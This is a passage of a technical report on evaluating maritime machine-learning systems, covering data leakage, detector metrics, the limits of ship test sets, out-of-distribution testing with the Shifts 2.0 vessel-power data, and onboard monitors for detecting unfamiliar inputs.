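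The best measurements of the effect on ship data come from underwater sound. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify whether a hydrophone recording came from a cargo ship, passenger ship, tug or tanker. They first split two existing datasets at random, so that the same ships appeared in training and testing, then split them again so that no ship appeared in both. With one way of processing the sound, accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on the DeepShip dataset and from 0.89 to 0.42 on the VTUAD dataset.

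Leakage also made the results look more certain than they were. Over five random splits of VTUAD, accuracy varied by only about 0.003, compared with 0.069 when no ship appeared in both the training and test data. On the researchers' own dataset, UniqueShip, leakage changed which model came first, although the top two were close without leakage. The effects may be larger or smaller for cameras, but a camera model can also memorise individual ships.

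Hashemi and colleagues recommend keeping all recordings of each ship in the same set, grouping background noise by day, and publishing the split. The equivalent for a ship's camera is to group images by voyage, and also by vessel if the same ferries appear on every trip. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (2025) groups its data by ship for the same reason.

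Image datasets differ in how carefully they separate related frames. *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023), a benchmark of lakes, rivers and seas, keeps all frames from a video sequence in the same set. *SeaDronesSee* (2021), a dataset of people in open water filmed from drones, cuts each video into three parts for training, validation and testing. This separates most neighbouring frames, but the same swimmers and water can appear in all three sets. The Singapore Maritime Dataset originally had no proposed split, according to *A Benchmark for Deep Learning Based Object Detection in Maritime* (2019), so two scores on it may come from splits of very different difficulty.

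Leakage can also occur between datasets. About a third of LaRS comes from MaSTr1325, an older training set, and another 99 frames come from the Singapore data. A developer who trains on either and then tests on LaRS may be testing on training images. When the source videos are unknown, developers can use software to look for near-duplicates. *SEALECT* (2026), a paper on finding similar vessels in image collections, grouped pictures by visual similarity before splitting them and removed 630 training images that were too close to test images. This method could still miss the same ferry photographed from another side.

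### How to score a detector

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure for a detector. If a prediction is a box drawn around a supposed vessel, a missed vessel produces no prediction and doesn't lower the score. Researchers therefore use other measures, all of which require them to decide first whether a predicted box matches a real object.

The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap, and a common rule accepts a match at 0.5 or above. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. For a buoy 8 pixels wide, a box that is 3 pixels too far to the left has an IoU of 5/11, or 0.45, and counts as an error. For a ship 200 pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.97.

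After matching the boxes, the tester counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and missed objects, or false negatives (FN):

precision = TP/(TP + FP)

recall = TP/(TP + FN)

If there are 100 vessels and the detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, its precision is 0.89 and its recall is 0.80. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.84 here. F1 weights false alarms and missed vessels equally, although a missed vessel is usually the greater danger at sea.

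Precision and recall depend on how confident the detector must be before it reports a box. Average precision (AP) combines them across all confidence thresholds. The tester ranks the boxes from most to least confident and plots precision against recall after each one. AP is the area under this curve. For example, suppose there are two boats and the detector produces three boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the detector has found the first boat and 2/3 when it has found the second, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes, such as ships and buoys. Many benchmarks also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and often report the result simply as AP.

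Average precision (AP) is useful for comparing models, but a ship runs its detector at one confidence setting. Two detectors with the same AP can miss different numbers of boats at that setting, so a surveyor needs to know their precision and recall there.

### High averages and missed boats

Some benchmarks use segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle instead of drawing boxes. Mean IoU is then the average overlap between the predicted and correct areas for each class. Another measure, panoptic quality, combines how many objects the model finds with how accurately it outlines them. Kiefer and colleagues report these scores from the 2026 challenges, in per cent:

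| Challenge and model | Average over all classes | Moving obstacles only |
|---|---|---|
| LaRS, panoptic segmentation (PanSR) | Panoptic quality 57.3 | Panoptic quality 43.0 |
| LaRS, small onboard computer (RSOS-Net) | Mean IoU 95.7 | Recall 67.9 |
| MULTIAQUA, several sensors, day and night (organisers' model) | Mean IoU 83.4 | IoU 70.1 by day, 37.0 at night |

PanSR, a model specialised for maritime scenes, beat all the entries in its challenge. Its average score covers eight classes of moving obstacle, such as boats, buoys and swimmers, and three classes of background (water, sky and fixed structures). It scores 95.4 on the background, which raises the average by 14 points.

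RSOS-Net won the previous year's contest for small computers and still has a better obstacle score than any of the 2026 entries. Its mean IoU is 95.7 out of 100, but it misses about a third of the moving obstacles by the benchmark's criterion. The mean IoU mostly reflects large areas of water, sky and shoreline, and a kayak covers too few pixels to affect it much.

In the MULTIAQUA challenge, the second-placed team averaged 64.2 although its IoU for moving obstacles at night was only 7.4. The ranking weights day and night equally, but good results on water and sky partly compensate for the missed obstacles.

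Distance can have a similar effect. In MODS, more than 97 per cent of the labelled obstacles are over 30 metres from the boat, so a detector could miss everything near the bow and its overall score would barely change. Bovcon and colleagues therefore report a separate score for obstacles within 15 metres. When the type of obstacle was ignored, the four detectors they tested had F1 scores of 0.09 to 0.18 over the whole image and 0.93 to 0.97 inside this zone. The low overall scores were mostly due to small, distant objects.

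The 15-metre zone suits the boat in the study, which would take ten seconds to cover that distance at 1.5 metres per second. A cargo ship at 12 knots covers it in under three seconds and can't turn or stop in that time. Many of the distant objects these detectors missed would already be urgent for the cargo ship.

A test score is evidence about a ship's system only if it comes from the version of the model that will run on the ship's own computer. The winning entry in the 2026 thermal challenge had an AP of 0.487 over the ten IoU thresholds and 0.827 at the 0.5 threshold alone, but it combined six models and took two to three minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. A ship at 12 knots travels about half a nautical mile in that time. The organisers' much simpler detector processed about 32 images per second, but its AP was 0.314. Small objects remained the main difficulty in the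 challenge, where 63.4 per cent of the objects covered less than 32 × 32 pixels.

### What maritime test sets contain

Even a large test set with no leakage gives a reliable estimate of performance in service only if it resembles the conditions there. The best-known public datasets come from a fairly narrow range of places and cameras.

| Dataset | Size | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|
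| Singapore Maritime Dataset (2017) | 20,367 colour frames from 51 videos | 40 videos from the shore and 11 from a vessel |
| SeaShips (2018) | 31,455 images | Fixed cameras along a coastline |
| MODS (2021) | 80,828 stereo images | A boat off Slovenia with its camera 0.7 metres above the water |
| LaRS (2023) | 4,006 labelled frames, 1,203 of them for testing | Lakes, rivers and seas, including web videos from around the world |
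| WUTDet (2026) | 100,576 images | Mostly a 35-metre supply vessel near Zhoushan, China |
| MaCVi thermal challenge (2026) | 1,258 images, 381 of them for testing | German, British and Dutch waters |

A camera on the bridge of a container ship films small boats from above, while the MODS camera filmed them from almost water level. The SeaShips images come from fixed coastal cameras, which don't pitch and roll, and the background behind the ships changes little. A good score on SeaShips is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a moving ship.

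The public version of SeaShips also contains very few small targets. Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, counted 15 among its 9,221 labelled ships, using the same limit of 32 × 32 pixels. A detector could miss all 15 and lose only 0.16 percentage points of recall. In the researchers' own dataset, about 35 per cent of the ships are small, which is closer to what a lookout sees in open water.

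WUTDet has other gaps because its makers removed images without ships and images with severe blur. Without images of empty sea, the dataset can't be used to measure how often a detector raises a false alarm there, although an ocean-going ship spends much of its time in such conditions. Removing blurred images excludes some of those that a wet or vibrating camera would produce. Only 578 of the roughly 20,000 validation and test images, about 3 per cent, show low light, although a ship on a long voyage may spend half its time in darkness.

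Label errors also affect the score. In the thermal challenge, the third-placed team found that wind turbines were labelled inconsistently. Correcting the labels raised AP by 0.027, more than the 0.018 gap between first and third place. Žust and colleagues corrected about 3,600 labels of individual obstacles while preparing LaRS. If the people labelling a test set overlook the same faint boats as the detector, those misses will not lower the score.

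A developer can make up for some of these gaps by scoring each condition separately and weighting the results by how often the ship will meet it. This works only if the test set has enough examples of each condition. The test set in the study of AIS tracks has 382 examples, but only 12 are fishing vessels. Even if the model classified all 12 correctly, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate for fishing vessels would be 22 per cent. To show that a camera misses fewer than 5 per cent of unlit fishing boats at night, a developer would need about 60 independent encounters with no misses.

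## How is performance outside the training distribution measured?

Reweighting a test score helps only with conditions that the test set contains. If the test set has no images of ice, the developer has no results for ice to reweight. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance characterisation tests the system in the missing conditions. The right test depends on what has changed, because some changes need new data and others need only a new calculation.

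### Four kinds of shift

Labelled data have a joint probability distribution p(x, y), where x is the input, such as an image, and y is the right answer. A distribution shift is a difference in this distribution between the training data and the data a model receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

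In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, fog makes a ferry look paler than the ferries in the training set, but the correct label is still "ferry". Moving the camera also changes the inputs. From 20 metres above the water, a boat 500 metres away appears about 2.3 degrees below the horizon, compared with 0.6 degrees from 5 metres. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including blurred cameras, vibrating mounts and worse weather than the designers expected.

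In a label shift, the frequency of each kind of object, p(y), changes, but each kind looks the same as before. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of cargo ships and 8 per cent of fishing boats. If a tenth of the vessels are fishing boats, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8, or 1.7 per cent. On a fishing ground where half the vessels are fishing boats, the rate is 4.5 per cent. The developer can calculate the new rate from existing test results if the fishing boats there look like those in the test set.

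In a concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. Weed and barnacles increase a hull's resistance, so a ship that needed 6,000 kW to make 12 knots with a clean hull might need 6,600 kW two years later in the same weather. A model whose only inputs are speed, loading and weather can't give both answers, however much data it has. The developer has to add an input that tracks the state of the hull or retrain the model regularly.

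The sea may also contain classes of object that are missing from the training data, such as drifting containers. Hodge and colleagues count this as a label shift. The tester can't calculate a miss rate for these objects from old test results if the test set didn't include them, so the tester has to collect examples and check whether the detector reports them at all, even under the wrong label. The ship may still manoeuvre safely if the detector labels a container "buoy", but not if it misses the container.

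Hodge and colleagues also distinguish inputs outside the ODD from inputs inside it that the training data cover poorly. The second group, which includes the night traffic in the first section's example, matters more for this kind of testing because the ship is allowed to operate in those conditions.

### From the ODD to a boundary

The tester first lists the conditions that can vary. The container ship's ODD supplies visibility, wave height, traffic and location. The list also needs conditions that affect the sensor but seldom appear in an ODD, such as the height of the sun and salt on the lens. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of maritime vision, reports that fog, rain, darkness and strong reflections can make a detector miss vessels or confuse them with waves, wakes and shoreline structures. The tester should therefore record misses,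 false alarms and the model's confidence as each condition varies.

The next step is to build a test set for each of several levels along an axis, preferably in physical units. Under a common definition, visibility V is the distance at which fog leaves 5 per cent of an object's contrast. The share left at distance d is then about

exp(−3d/V)

A boat one mile away keeps 47 per cent of its contrast when visibility is four miles, 22 per cent when it is two miles and 5 per cent when it is one mile. Equal reductions in visibility therefore don't increase difficulty by equal amounts, so the visibility levels tested should be closest together near the expected limit.

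The tester then plots the error at each level to get a degradation curve. The results below are invented and assume 200 independent encounters per level. The upper bounds use the formula from the previous section.

| Visibility (nautical miles) | Vessels missed out of 200 | Miss rate | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 4% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 8% | 11.2% |
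| 1 | 50 | 25% | 30.0% |

If the flag state accepts a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, the boundary should be set at two miles, because at 1.5 miles the measured rate is below 10 per cent but its upper bound is above it. If the developer found the same miss rate over about 500 encounters at 1.5 miles, it could justify moving the boundary there. Below the boundary, the ship is not allowed to use the detector and has to rely on other means, such as radar and a lookout.

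A single OOD test is not enough, because the way performance declines varies with the model and the type of change. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested five image classifiers of that time on 1,000 photographs altered in ten ways, including blur, noise and darkening, at ten levels each. In most cases performance fell gradually as the alterations became stronger, and he concluded that such models were less brittle than their reputation suggested. However, some networks performed well under changes in brightness and others under noise, and many small obstructions, similar to snow, did more harm than one large obstruction covering the same area.

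Some newer tests have found much steeper losses. *AegisBench* (2026) applies graded weather and lighting effects to drone photographs used in search and rescue and measures how much of its recall each detector loses. Three detectors lose at most 11 per cent of their recall in rain but all of it in low light. The photographs don't come from ships, but a surveyor who saw only the rain results would not have known that these detectors fail in low light.

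The number of levels tested also matters, because a difference between two methods may become clear only at the higher levels. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) compares two methods for training software to land a drone at sea. Training used simulated sea states up to 5. At sea state 7, the median success rates were nearly equal, at 83.2 and 82.6 per cent. At sea state 8, they were 79.3 and 65.4 per cent, and at 10 they were 60 and 45.9 per cent.

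Errors can grow even more suddenly in models of machinery. In *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025), researchers trained two models of a shipboard carbon-capture plant under one operating condition and tested them under that condition and two others. The neural network's mean squared error was 0.0068 in the training condition, and 0.0313 and 0.8784 in the other two. The errors of a hybrid model, which includes physical equations, were 0.0040, 0.0101 and 0.1852. Including the equations reduced the error in all three conditions, but the hybrid model's error was still 46 times as high in the last condition as in the training condition.

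A model may also handle one kind of change in conditions better than another. *Hybrid state-space and attention neural operators for nonlinear structural dynamics* (2026) tests five models of an offshore structure on 450 extra simulations, half with steeper waves than in training and half with longer swell. The best model's mean errors rose by less than half a percentage point, but all five did worse in long swell than in steep waves. The wind stayed within its training range, so the result doesn't cover unfamiliar wind and waves together.

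### Combinations of conditions

Two conditions can each be ordinary and still be far from the training data when they occur together. The Mahalanobis distance, one of several measures Lohn mentions, takes this into account. For two inputs that lie a and b standard deviations from their training averages and have correlation ρ, it is

√((a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²))

Ships usually slow down in strong wind, so suppose speed and wind have a correlation of −0.6. For a ship going unusually fast in unusually light wind, with a = 2 and b = −2, the distance is 2.2. For a ship going equally fast in unusually strong wind, with a = 2 and b = 2, the distance is 4.5. Checking speed and wind separately would not show this difference.

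This distance works for a table of ship data but is less useful for raw images, where a single pixel means little. Lohn suggests that certifiers may have to use descriptive levels instead, from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD". Two assessors could easily disagree about where moderate fog belongs on this scale, so each level would need written criteria and example images.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five axes with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, or more than 200,000 encounters at 200 per combination. A standard experimental design covers every pair of levels with only 16 combinations, or 3,200 encounters. It could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as low sun, wet glass and a white hull. The people doing the risk assessment should add such combinations when they have reason to expect them.

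### Collected, altered and synthetic data

Real recordings are the most direct evidence, but people have to be at sea in the right conditions to make them. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, in *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics*, reserved the foggy, dark and otherwise difficult footage in a trawler dataset for testing. They used the rest to train ten detectors of each of four sizes. Average precision was lower on the reserved footage at every size, so a larger model did not solve the problem. They sorted the footage by eye into only two groups, and later called for several test sets with different degrees of distribution shift.

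Muhovič and Perš (2025), in *MULTIAQUA*, say that collecting data in darkness or bad weather can be difficult and dangerous. Their dataset comes from about 12 hours of recording in Slovenia, with no rain or snow and only one night session. They recorded that session on a river where they had also recorded three daytime sessions, which helps separate the effect of darkness from that of a new place. But the day-to-night drop in MULTIAQUA scores reported in the previous section is based on a single night, and it can't show how much results vary between nights or on the open sea.

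Comparing scores from unrelated datasets gives weaker evidence. *MVTD* (2025), which introduces a dataset for tracking objects in maritime video, reports that most of 14 general-purpose trackers do worse on it than on other benchmarks. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar scenes, but the maritime videos could also be harder, even for a tracker trained on maritime video.

Altered data avoid this problem because the tester compares the same photograph with and without added fog or rain, and the original labels still apply. However, the alterations can be unrealistic. Fog hides distant boats more than near ones, as the formula above shows, so a filter that whitens the whole image evenly imitates it poorly. The tester should compare results on altered images with results on at least a small set of photographs taken in real fog or rain. *AegisBench* mentions one drone dataset, HazyDet, that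 pairs artificial haze with real foggy photographs.

Simulated conditions can differ greatly in difficulty from real ones. Lohn cites speech-recognition results in which an older system, Deep Speech 2, got 21.6 per cent of words wrong in real background noise and 42.6 per cent wrong in simulated noise. People also did much worse on the simulated recordings. The simulated noise made that test too hard, but a fog filter that is too mild would make a test too easy.

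Image generators can add hazards that would be dangerous to stage. For *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), researchers filmed a real diver-warning flag from a small research vessel, but used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to insert fire, smoke and warning signs into other frames. Such edits can introduce mistakes. *SEALECT* points out that a vessel's plausible size and angle depend on the camera's viewpoint and the horizon. A detector may miss a pasted-in boat because the editing put it at the wrong angle, or find one by reacting to an unnatural edge.

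Synthetic data come entirely from a physical model or simulator. The tester can produce any number of examples at any level, with exact answers, but only for effects the model includes. The ship-power data in the next example show how much this limitation can matter.

### The vessel power task in Shifts 2.0

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) provides four years of data from one merchant ship, with a fixed division into familiar and shifted conditions. The data come from DeepSea, a company that models ships' performance. Sensors on board took readings every minute. A model must predict propeller shaft power from the ship's draught, speed through the water, acceleration, wind, currents, waves and time since its last dry-dock cleaning.

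The researchers split the records by wind speed and time. Wind speed is a proxy for unmeasured parts of the sea state, and time is a proxy for hull fouling and sensor drift.

| Part of the data | Wind (knots) | Period | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Below 19 | 39.4 months after dry-docking | 530,706 |
| Development, familiar | Below 19 | Same as training | 18,368 |
| Development, shifted | 19 to 26 | 6.6 more recent months | 18,368 |
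| Evaluation, familiar | Below 19 | Same as training | 47,227 |
| Evaluation, shifted | 19 to 40 | Most recent 18 months | 47,227 |

The periods add up to more than four years, so some of them probably overlap. The ship was not cleaned during the study, so the latest records have longer times since dry-docking than any in the training set. For a model that takes time since dry-docking as an input, fouling is therefore partly a covariate shift. It is still a concept shift to the extent that weed grows at an uneven rate.

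The main error measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Each model outputs an uncertainty estimate with every prediction, and Malinin and colleagues measure whether the less certain predictions have larger errors. They rank the predictions from most to least certain and add them one at a time, counting the error of those not yet added as zero. They calculate the mean squared error over the whole set after each addition. The area under the resulting curve is called R-AUC, and a smaller area is better.

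For example, four predictions with errors of 100, 100, 200 and 400 kW have a mean squared error of 55,000 kW². R-AUC is 12,500 if the model is least certain about the predictions with the largest errors, and 42,500 if it is most certain about them. Random uncertainties would give about 27,500, half the mean squared error. A second measure, F1-AUC, treats errors below 500 kW as acceptable and scores how well low uncertainty identifies the acceptable predictions. A higher F1-AUC is better.

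Each baseline model is an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten networks. The variational networks learn a range for each parameter instead of one value. DeepSea's "symbolic" networks include known physics, such as the roughly cubic relation between speed and power. The table gives the RMSE in kW on the evaluation data.

| Ensemble | Real, familiar | Real, shifted | Synthetic, familiar | Synthetic, shifted | Synthetic, all combinations |
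|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,076 | 1,099 | 1,427 |
| Variational networks | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,069 | 1,104 | 1,446 |
| Symbolic networks | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,117 | 1,133 | 1,204 |

On the real data, the variational ensemble's RMSE was 52 per cent higher in the shifted conditions, and its average percentage error rose from 5.4 to 8.1 per cent. On the milder development shift, the RMSE rose by about 20 per cent. These results give two steps of a degradation curve, but wind and time change together in both, so the stronger wind's effect on the error can't be separated from that of the dirtier hull. A test set with recent records in light wind and another with early records in strong wind would help to separate the two effects.

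The scores under familiar conditions may also be slightly too good. If the researchers drew individual minutes at random, many evaluation records come from a minute before or after a training record, which is the leakage problem from the previous section. Leakage would then explain part of the gap between familiar and shifted conditions.

The model's uncertainty estimates also became less useful. The variational ensemble's R-AUC rose from 415,000 to 1,407,000 kW². Some of this increase comes from the larger errors, but R-AUC also rose relative to the mean squared error, from 27 to 39 per cent, closer to the 50 per cent expected from random uncertainties. F1-AUC fell from 0.525 to 0.398. The estimates would have been a worse guide for a crew in strong wind, when reliable ones would be most useful.

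Malinin and colleagues made the synthetic versions by replacing the measured power with the output of a physics-based model of the ship and adding random noise. On these versions, the same shift increased the variational ensemble's RMSE by only 3 per cent. The physics-based model calculates power from the recorded inputs, so it leaves out unmeasured factors such as water temperature and irregular fouling. A developer who had only the synthetic data could have concluded that strong wind hardly affected the ensemble's accuracy.

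Synthetic data were more useful for testing unusual combinations. The researchers created about 2.5 million examples in which speed, wind, waves and the other inputs varied independently, including high speed in extreme weather. The symbolic networks had the lowest error on these examples, although they were the worst on the real data. Some of the combinations may never occur, but they are still worth testing. A route-planning program looks for the lowest predicted fuel use, so it may choose a state because the model underestimates the ship's fuel use there.

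### Power predictions in a strong headwind

Tsompopoulou, Athanassopoulos and colleagues did a related analysis at DeepSea in *On the Evaluation of Uncertainty of AI models for Ship Powering*, using synthetic power values for a 292-metre bulk carrier and the same wind and time limits. An ensemble of ordinary networks had an RMSE of 574 kW in familiar conditions, 691 kW in the milder shift and 732 kW in the stronger one.

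Much of this increase could come from noise that the researchers added, if they scored the predictions against the noisy values. No model can predict this noise, and its standard deviation grows with the wind, from 250 kW at 10 knots to 1,000 kW at 40 knots.

The plots of power against speed are more informative because they include the exact answer. The predictions agreed with it in calm air and in 16-knot headwinds and tailwinds. In a 33-knot headwind, however, the model underestimated the power needed at high speeds, which is the dangerous direction of error for a ship close to shore. Its stated uncertainty was too small to cover the error, even though the plotted limits were three standard deviations wide.

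Tsompopoulou and colleagues conclude that uncertainty tracks the loss of accuracy well enough to help assess a model after deployment, when the true values are unknown. Their average results support this, but the headwind case is a serious exception. Part of the uncertainty estimate comes from differences between the predictions of ten networks. Because all ten have the same structure and were trained on the same data, they can make the same error when extrapolating. A developer should therefore check uncertainty separately for each dangerous condition as well as on average.

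Later researchers have used the Shifts data to test new training methods. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) reports results on the shifted development set because public access to the evaluation set was restricted. These results cover winds of 19 to 26 knots, so they can't be compared directly with the 2022 results, which cover winds up to 40 knots.

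In *Physics-guided Neural Network-based Shaft Power Prediction for Vessels*, Altan, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) tested models on four cargo ships, always using test data from a later period than the training data. For Vessel A, the training data covered 2022 and the test data 2023. The ship was in dry dock in November 2022, so only about seven weeks of the training data came from after the docking, while all of the test data did, though the model's inputs included days since dry-docking.

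An ordinary network had an average error of 15.8 per cent on Vessel A and 11.8 per cent on Vessel B, where the training data included a full year after docking and the test lasted only ten weeks. Too little training data from the newly docked hull may explain the higher error on Vessel A, but the ships and seasons also differed.

Altan and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty for departing from physical formulas, which reduced the error on Vessel A to 14.5 per cent. But they chose the strength of the penalty by its performance on the test set, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. This mistake is particularly harmful in an OOD test, because the model is supposed to be tested on conditions that were not used to adjust it.

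### How much rare conditions add to the error rate

Errors under unusual conditions matter more if the ship meets those conditions often. Let π be the share of inputs in service that are OOD, e_in the error rate on familiar inputs and e_out the error rate on OOD inputs. Every input belongs to one group or the other, so the error rate in service is

e = (1 − π)·e_in + π·e_out

Suppose a model makes one error in 10,000 on familiar inputs, one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the OOD error rate e_out is 0.18, which corresponds to the OOD accuracy of 0.82 in Bureau Veritas' example. Familiar inputs contribute 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.00010, to the total error rate, and OOD inputs contribute 0.001 × 0.18, or 0.00018. The total is 0.00028, and almost two thirds of it comes from OOD inputs, although they are only a thousandth of all inputs. Halving the OOD error rate would reduce the total by 32 per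 cent, compared with 18 per cent for halving the error rate on familiar inputs.

OOD inputs cause a smaller share of the errors when a model is less accurate on ordinary inputs. The detector in Bureau Veritas' example has an error rate of 0.095 on its ordinary test set. With the same π and e_out, OOD inputs would cause only about 0.2 per cent of its errors, so the developer should work on ordinary conditions first.

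Lohn makes a similar argument using safety integrity levels, which specify how reliable a safety function must be. For functions used continuously, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 sets targets from roughly one failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4. For functions used occasionally, the targets range from one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000.

He then compares these targets with image recognition. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the lowest aviation target he lists, it would need an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The best image classifiers in 2020 were wrong on more than one image in 100, even on data like their training data.

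This comparison is harsh because it treats every error on an image as a failure of the whole system. A ship can usually tolerate one missed frame, and Lohn notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Radar and a lookout could compensate for some of the camera's misses. But fog can impair both the camera and the lookout, so their failures are less independent in some of the conditions where the ship most needs a backup.

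Lohn also says that a certifier has to estimate both how often out-of-distribution inputs occur and how badly the model performs on them. He proposes setting a required performance for each degree of shift. The formula extends to this case. If π_k is the share of inputs at shift level k and e_k is the error rate at that level, the total error rate is the sum of π_k·e_k over all levels. A run-time detector that hands control to a person can prevent some of these errors, but Lohn argues that it isn't enough where the system has no safe alternative to continuing.

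### Unknown frequencies and unforeseen conditions

The hardest number to obtain is π. Weather and traffic records can help for conditions that someone has listed. For example, a shipping company can find out how many hours a year a route has winds above 19 knots or visibility below two miles. But no record gives the frequency of an unfamiliar paint scheme or a combination of conditions nobody thought of.

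Uncertainty about π can make the estimated total error rate unreliable. In the example above, a π of 0.0001 gives a total error rate of about 0.00012, and a π of 0.01 gives 0.0019, which is 16 times as high. To show with 95 per cent confidence that π is below 0.001, the developer would need about 3,000 independent inputs with no OOD cases, and a reliable way to recognise such cases.

An annual average can also hide a dangerous period. OOD inputs tend to arrive together, because conditions such as fog may last all night. Throughout such a night, every input is OOD and the error rate is 0.18, whatever the average for the year. A ship therefore needs a boundary for each measurable condition as well as an acceptable total error rate.

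Test designers can include only conditions they can imagine. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get "lucky" on a fixed set of samples and still fail in service. Hodge and colleagues recommend that independent testers verify a model before deployment. These testers may think of hazards the developer did not, especially if they include seafarers who know the route. Incident reports also reveal hazards, but only after something has gone wrong.

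An OOD test set also becomes less useful as developers act on its results. If a detector does badly in fog, it makes sense to train it on foggy images, but fog is then part of the training distribution. Testing the detector again on similar images shows whether the retraining worked, but not how well it handles other unfamiliar conditions. The developer should keep some kinds of distribution shift out of both training and model selection, and replace them once their results have influenced the design.

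A single OOD accuracy depends on how many test images come from each condition. Suppose a test set has 500 images taken at dusk, with an accuracy of 0.90, and 500 taken in fog at night, with an accuracy of 0.74. Adding another 500 dusk images at the same accuracy raises the overall figure from 0.82 to 0.85 without any change to the model. A useful report gives the result for each condition and level, the number of independent voyages the images came from, whether the images are real, altered or synthetic, and the score on familiar data by the same measure.

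## Can a system on board tell that it has left the conditions it was trained for?

A visibility limit of two miles protects a ship only if something on board detects when visibility falls below it. In paragraph 8.3.2.2 of the MASS Code, IMO gives this task to the autonomous system, which "should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD". The paragraph doesn't specify how often the system may fail to detect that it has left the ODD or raise a false alarm, so the submitter and the flag state have to settle both rates.

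### Declared limits and unfamiliar inputs

An onboard system can check the limits written into an ODD by comparing them with current conditions. The container ship's computer compares measured visibility with the two-mile limit, and the ship's position with the edge of the southern Baltic. IMO's outline for a ConOps also mentions limits on wind speed, water depth, and day or night operation, all of which a ship can measure or look up.

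An instrument on the mast measures the fog around the ship but not the fog bank a mile ahead. If visibility hovers around two miles, a single threshold could switch the camera detector on and off every few minutes, so the designer might switch it off when visibility falls to 2 miles and back on only when it rises to 2.5. IMO also wants an alert when a critical system "is about to exceed" its ODD, which requires tracking how conditions change. If visibility is four miles and drops by a tenth of a mile each minute, the crew has 20 minutes before visibility reaches the two-mile limit.

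An input may be unfamiliar to the model but still within the declared limits. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car made for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. For the container ship's camera, the equivalents could be an Arctic ice field, a local ferry with an unusual hull, and an ordinary buoy that the detector keeps missing. The position check would rule out the ice field, but no instrument would reveal a problem with the ferry or the buoy.

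Researchers call a program that looks for unfamiliar inputs an OOD detector or a run-time monitor. "Monitor" is clearer on a ship that already has an object detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based landing, cites earlier work on both ODD monitoring and OOD detection. The MASS Code mentions only the ODD, so a submitter could try to satisfy paragraph 8.3.2.2 with weather instruments and a position fix. The ODD could include a limit on the monitor's score so that the check also covers unfamiliar images.

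### How a monitor scores an input

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_j)

Suppose the classes are ship, buoy and kayak. Logits of 12, 7 and 7 give "ship" a probability of 0.987. Logits of 2, −3 and −3 give it the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can't output "none of these". For an image of a drifting container, it may assign nearly all the probability to one of the three classes.

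An energy score keeps the information about size that softmax discards:

E = −log Σ exp(f_k)

The energy is about −12 for the larger logits and −2 for the smaller ones. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is above a threshold. It misses an unfamiliar object that produces large logits, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

Other monitors use an earlier layer, where the network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. The developer records the average features of each class and how the features vary together. At sea, the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance from a new image to the nearest class average and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. However, the network learned these features to separate its known classes. If that never required distinguishing wet glass from dry, the features of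 an image taken through a wet lens may look normal.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through a network several times, randomly disabling different units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. An ensemble compares the outputs of separately trained networks instead. One measure of this variation, mutual information, is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If five runs give "ship" a probability of 0.99 and five give "buoy" 0.99, the mutual information is 0.64. If all ten runs give each class 0.5, it is zero, because the predictions are identical even though each is uncertain. Both methods need several runs per image, and all the runs can make the same mistake, as the power models in the previous section did in a strong headwind. Hodge and colleagues consider such approximations insufficient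 for most safety-critical uses at run time, though suitable for verification and for systems with low safety integrity levels.

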